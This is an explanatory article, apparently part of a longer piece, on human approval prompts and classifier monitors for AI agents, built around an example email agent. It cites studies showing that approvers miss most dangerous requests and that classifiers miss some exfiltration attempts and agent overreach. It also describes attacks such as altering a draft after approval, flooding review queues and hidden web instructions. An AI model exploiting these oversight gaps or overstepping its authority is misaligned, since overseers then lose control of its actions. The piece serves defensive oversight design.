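If the agent corrects a typo after Priya has accepted, she has to approve the email again. That is annoying, but without this rule an attacker could get her approval for a harmless draft and then change it. The fingerprint covers a link's web address but not the document behind it, so someone could add customer names to the document after Priya has read it. To prevent this, the software should record the document's version or send a fixed copy.

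Because the rules or the people may also have changed, Zhu and Wang propose that the software reload the current request, policy and context and decide again before it acts on an approved draft. If Dan had left the sales team in the meantime, the policy check would block the export despite Priya's approval. They haven't tested this step, because their experiments ended when the software created the draft.

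If nobody answers, the email stays unsent. Clawvisor instructs agents not to treat a timeout as a rejection, and to resume waiting on the same request instead of filing a new one. An agent that asked again every two minutes would fill Priya's queue with copies. The 15 minutes start only when she accepts, so she doesn't have to rush her decision. The waiting request needs its own, longer limit, perhaps the end of the next working day, after which Dan has to ask again.

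### What a high approval rate shows

Anthropic says Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. The company thinks a rate this high suggests that many users click without reading. That may be true, but the rate alone isn't enough to show it, because most of the requests are probably legitimate.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a company's agent sends 200 emails a day, 12% of them to first-time recipients. One email in 10,000 is harmful, and it always goes to a first-time recipient. If every email to a first-time recipient needs approval, then:

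- prompts per day = 200 × 0.12 = 24
- harmful emails per day = 200 × 0.0001 = 0.02, or one every 50 days
- prompts per harmful email = 24 ÷ 0.02 = 1,200

A perfect approver would approve all but one request in 1,200, while an approver who never read the requests would approve them all. The only way to tell them apart is to see what they do with a harmful request.

Maya could narrow the rule to require approval only when an email to a first-time recipient also contains sensitive data. Suppose 10% of emails to first-time recipients meet that condition, and the software detects the sensitive data in four out of five harmful ones. The table assumes 250 working days a year.

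| | All first-time recipients | First-time recipients and sensitive data |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per day | 24 | 2.4 |
| Harmful emails per year that trigger a prompt | 5 | 4 |
| Harmful emails per year sent without a prompt | 0 | 1 |
| Prompts per harmful email that triggers one | 1,200 | 150 |

The narrower rule removes nine in ten prompts, but it lets one harmful email a year go out without anyone seeing it. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how carefully Priya reviews the emails she is shown. If she catches 30% of the harmful emails under the broad rule, she stops 1.5 of the five sent each year. Under the narrow rule she sees only four of them, so she has to catch more than 37.5% of those to stop more than she did before.

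### Do people catch harmful requests?

Doubts about permission prompts predate AI agents. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Felt and colleagues, which found that few people paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown when installing an app.

Anthropic tested human approval in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six of the commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have blocked 943 (89.6%).

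Fatigue explains part of this, but the testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. After 50 or more prompts, they blocked about 5%. If Priya's attention fell in the same way, the extra harmful emails she caught under the narrower rule would easily outnumber the one it lets through, but she would still miss most of the others.

Anthropic published the study to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a mistake couldn't damage anything of their own, and a shell command is harder to read than an email with a customer list attached. Priya might well do better for these reasons. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to attribute to these differences without a test showing that they explain it.

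Better approval screens seem to help. Hossain and colleagues gave each of 80 volunteers one of four designs and had them judge six legitimate and six unsafe requests.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
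| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points between the last two screens could be due to chance. Half the requests in this study were unsafe, which probably made the volunteers more suspicious than Priya would be after hundreds of harmless emails. Even so, the volunteers who saw the best screen approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

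Fewer prompts don't guarantee closer attention. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided on every action. A second group decided only on ten actions that a model referred to them, including all seven excessive ones. A third group wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and decided on the actions those rules left open.

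The first group approved 40.3% of the excessive actions and the second approved 46.1%, although it had far fewer prompts to read. The third group approved 66.8% of those it was asked about. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the rules left the decision to a later prompt. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Everyone in the third group who was asked whether the agent could call the airport to confirm a flight said yes, and many travellers would welcome such a call. The sessions were too short to show what happens after weeks of prompts, and Yan did not randomly assign some members of the third group. The study supports the claim that people often put off decisions by choosing "ask" more strongly than the claim that writing rules makes them careless.

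Priya may not notice when she stops reading carefully. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users are often unaware of lapses in their oversight. The paper combined a preliminary study of 12 people with an experiment on 36 people using a coding agent. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said that how closely they watched an agent depended on the apparent risk, their trust in the agent, the time they had and how tired they were. Maya could measure Priya's attention by occasionally adding a harmful test request that the software will never send, much as companies test employees with fake phishing emails.

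### Work that waits or never gets done

Approval takes time even when the request is harmless. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the median time per prompt with the best screen was 33 seconds. At that rate, Priya would spend about 13 minutes a day on the 24 daily prompts, plus the time lost to interruptions. Under the narrower rule, she would spend little more than a minute.

People also refuse legitimate requests. The volunteers rejected 17 of 120 harmless requests with the best screen and 10 of 120 with the simplest. At the higher rate, Priya would wrongly stop three or four of the 24 emails a day. She would probably do better, because she knows the company's business and wouldn't expect half the requests to be harmful. In Yan's study, where people supervised a task they had just read about, those who decided on every action allowed 94.1% of the required ones. These losses are in addition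 to any tasks that the provenance rules block.

Delays get longer outside office hours. If the agent asks for approval at 6 p.m. on Friday and Priya sees the request at 9 a.m. on Monday, the email waits 63 hours. Maya can name a weekend deputy with the same authority, and the agent can send a short acknowledgement that contains no private information. For emergencies, UT Austin's lecture allows an exceptional path with a stronger identity check, more logging and a review afterwards. Without an emergency path, people will be tempted to share Priya's login.

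The rule works poorly for sales outreach because the job is writing to strangers. If all 200 daily emails went to new prospects, Priya would get 200 approval prompts a day. For this kind of work, Nylas suggests sending limits and checks for unusual recipients in addition to human approval.

Maya could reduce the risk further by giving outreach to a separate agent with no access to the mailbox or customer records. Priya would approve the list of prospects, the template and a daily limit, and the software would block any email outside them. The agent could still make a mistake that embarrassed the company, but it couldn't send a stranger the customer export. Replies from prospects would have to go to a person or another agent, since the outreach agent couldn't look up the information needed to answer them.

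Inconvenience can also become a security problem when people switch the check off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. Some users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Problem reports can't show how common this is, but Anthropic says that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission prompts turned off.

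### Ways to ask less often

Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found that users often had to choose between frequent permission prompts and an automatic reviewer they could barely inspect or control. Maya can reduce the number of prompts in several ways, but each has a drawback.

Priya could approve a whole task, such as "arrange Thursday's meeting with the consultant", and let the agent carry out the steps. Clawvisor works this way, but its instructions still call for separate approval of anything that sends, changes or deletes data. But Priya would be deciding before the agent has read anything, so she can't judge an address or a file that it finds later. Clawvisor warns that an overly broad task makes the approval less meaningful, yet its example of a standing task lets the agent read all email on any topic until the user revokes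 it.

People may examine plans more closely than single actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Anthropic doesn't say how many of those rejections were about safety, and a user may reject a plan because it would produce bad code.

The software could remember Priya's decisions and reuse them. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports a system that predicted people's permission choices with 85.1% accuracy, or 94.4% when it was confident. Even its confident predictions were wrong about once in 18 times. Accuracy also measures only how well the system copies a person's choices, not whether those choices were good, and a person who approves every request is the easiest to copy.

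A remembered decision should cover only similar cases. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a study of 203 people in the US, who would share the same kind of data with one app or for one purpose but not another. If Priya lets the agent send a consultant the renewal totals, the software can remember that address and that kind of data for the length of the project, but her approval shouldn't extend to phone numbers. Claude Code users often save much broader permissions. Many let the agent run any Python or Node program, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing any command.

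Priya could instead review drafts in batches at 11 a.m. and 4 p.m. This would reduce her interruptions from 24 a day to two, but urgent emails would wait, and a long list would tempt her to approve everything at once. The software could put emails with new recipients or sensitive attachments at the top and require a separate decision for each.

The timing of checks matters in other kinds of work. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou et al., 2025), 48 people supervised agents on tasks with several steps. Checking at selected points during the task cut completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. It saved time because people found mistakes before the agent had built on them. That is a good reason to review a draft before other work depends on it, but the study measured how quickly people repaired errors, not whether they noticed attacks.

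### A classifier in place of the approver

A classifier can check each action and leave only the doubtful ones to Priya. Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. A quick first check is set to err towards blocking, and a slower one reviews whatever the first flagged. Both receive the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results from its tools, so the agent can't persuade the classifier to allow an action, and text hidden in a web page doesn't reach it.

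The two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. They missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

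If those rates held for email, the classifier would wrongly stop about five of the 1,200 emails to first-time recipients for each harmful one. Priya could review those few carefully. But between 6% and 17% of harmful emails would go out without anyone looking at them. The rates come from coding, so they indicate how large the saving could be more than what Maya should expect.

Anthropic's other evidence is mixed. In an outside test with hidden instructions, none of 720 attacks succeeded against its latest models with the classifier on. Without the classifier, 0.09% succeeded on average, so the models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. A more relevant comparison covers sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. However,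 users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

Like the systems that track provenance, Anthropic's classifier treats the user's messages as trusted, so for a mail agent it would also need the gateway's record of who wrote each one. The classifier doesn't receive tool results, so it can't distinguish an identifier the agent found in a search from one the agent made up, and it might treat an invented email address the same as a real one.

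### Widening permissions with experience

Maya could start by having Priya approve everything, then remove approval prompts once the agent has done well for a while. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends increasing an agent's independence in steps like this and reducing it again after failures.

A clean record is weak evidence about rare harm. If one email in 10,000 is harmful and each email is independent, the chance that the first 1,000 include no harmful ones is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. Maya would need about 30,000 emails without a harmful one to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 10,000. At 200 a day, that would take 150 working days, and someone would have to check every email well enough to notice the harm. An attacker could also wait until the approval prompts had stopped, and she would need a new record for each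 new model.

Experience is more useful for judging harmless mistakes, which happen often enough to count. After a month, Maya may know that the agent always picks the right meeting time and can let it send calendar replies to colleagues without her approval. She will have learned little about whether it would send the customer export to a stranger.

### Official guidance and the case against relying on approval

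The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend requiring human approval at decision steps and having agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they call for approval "where the cost of error is high", such as when sending data out of a network. They suggest that several AI agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve those with high stakes. Several agents' approvals may add less protection than they seem to, because agents that run on the same model and read the same text could all make the same mistake.

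The guidance also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that rules out giving a mail agent access to customer records, even with Priya's approval. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals the same advice and again recommended that a person review, approve and monitor what agents do.

Other guidance doesn't require approval before every action. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency also accepts "human-on-the-loop" oversight, where a person watches the agent and can step in, though it wants people to be able to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions. Watching works for changes that someone can undo, but with email it helps only if the software holds each message for a few minutes before sending it. According to Zhu and Wang, OWASP recommends least privilege and approval for high-impact actions. In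 its own list, however, OWASP describes the approver's trust in the agent as something an attacker can exploit.

One argument against relying on human approval is that people miss most harmful requests when those are rare. Another is that attackers can plan for the approval step by writing a request that looks routine or, as Zhu and Wang warn, by flooding the review queue. Approval can also make a bad decision look legitimate afterwards, because the log records that a person agreed. The agencies themselves advise against depending on any single safeguard and note that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

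Software often does better when it has the facts it needs. Hossain and colleagues also tested the monitor that tracked where data came from, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When they let it block actions without asking anyone, the share of runs in which one agent did something unsafe fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The monitor had the user's limits in a form it could check, and Maya's software will have those limits only if someone writes them down.

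Priya has information that the software lacks, such as whether the consultant's project requires individual customer records or only totals. Maya should save the prompts for such questions and leave the rest to the policy check, which can compare an address with the directory more reliably than Priya can. Passwords should remain denied outright under rule 6, because changing "deny" to "ask" would mean that Priya could approve the stranger's request by mistake on a busy afternoon.
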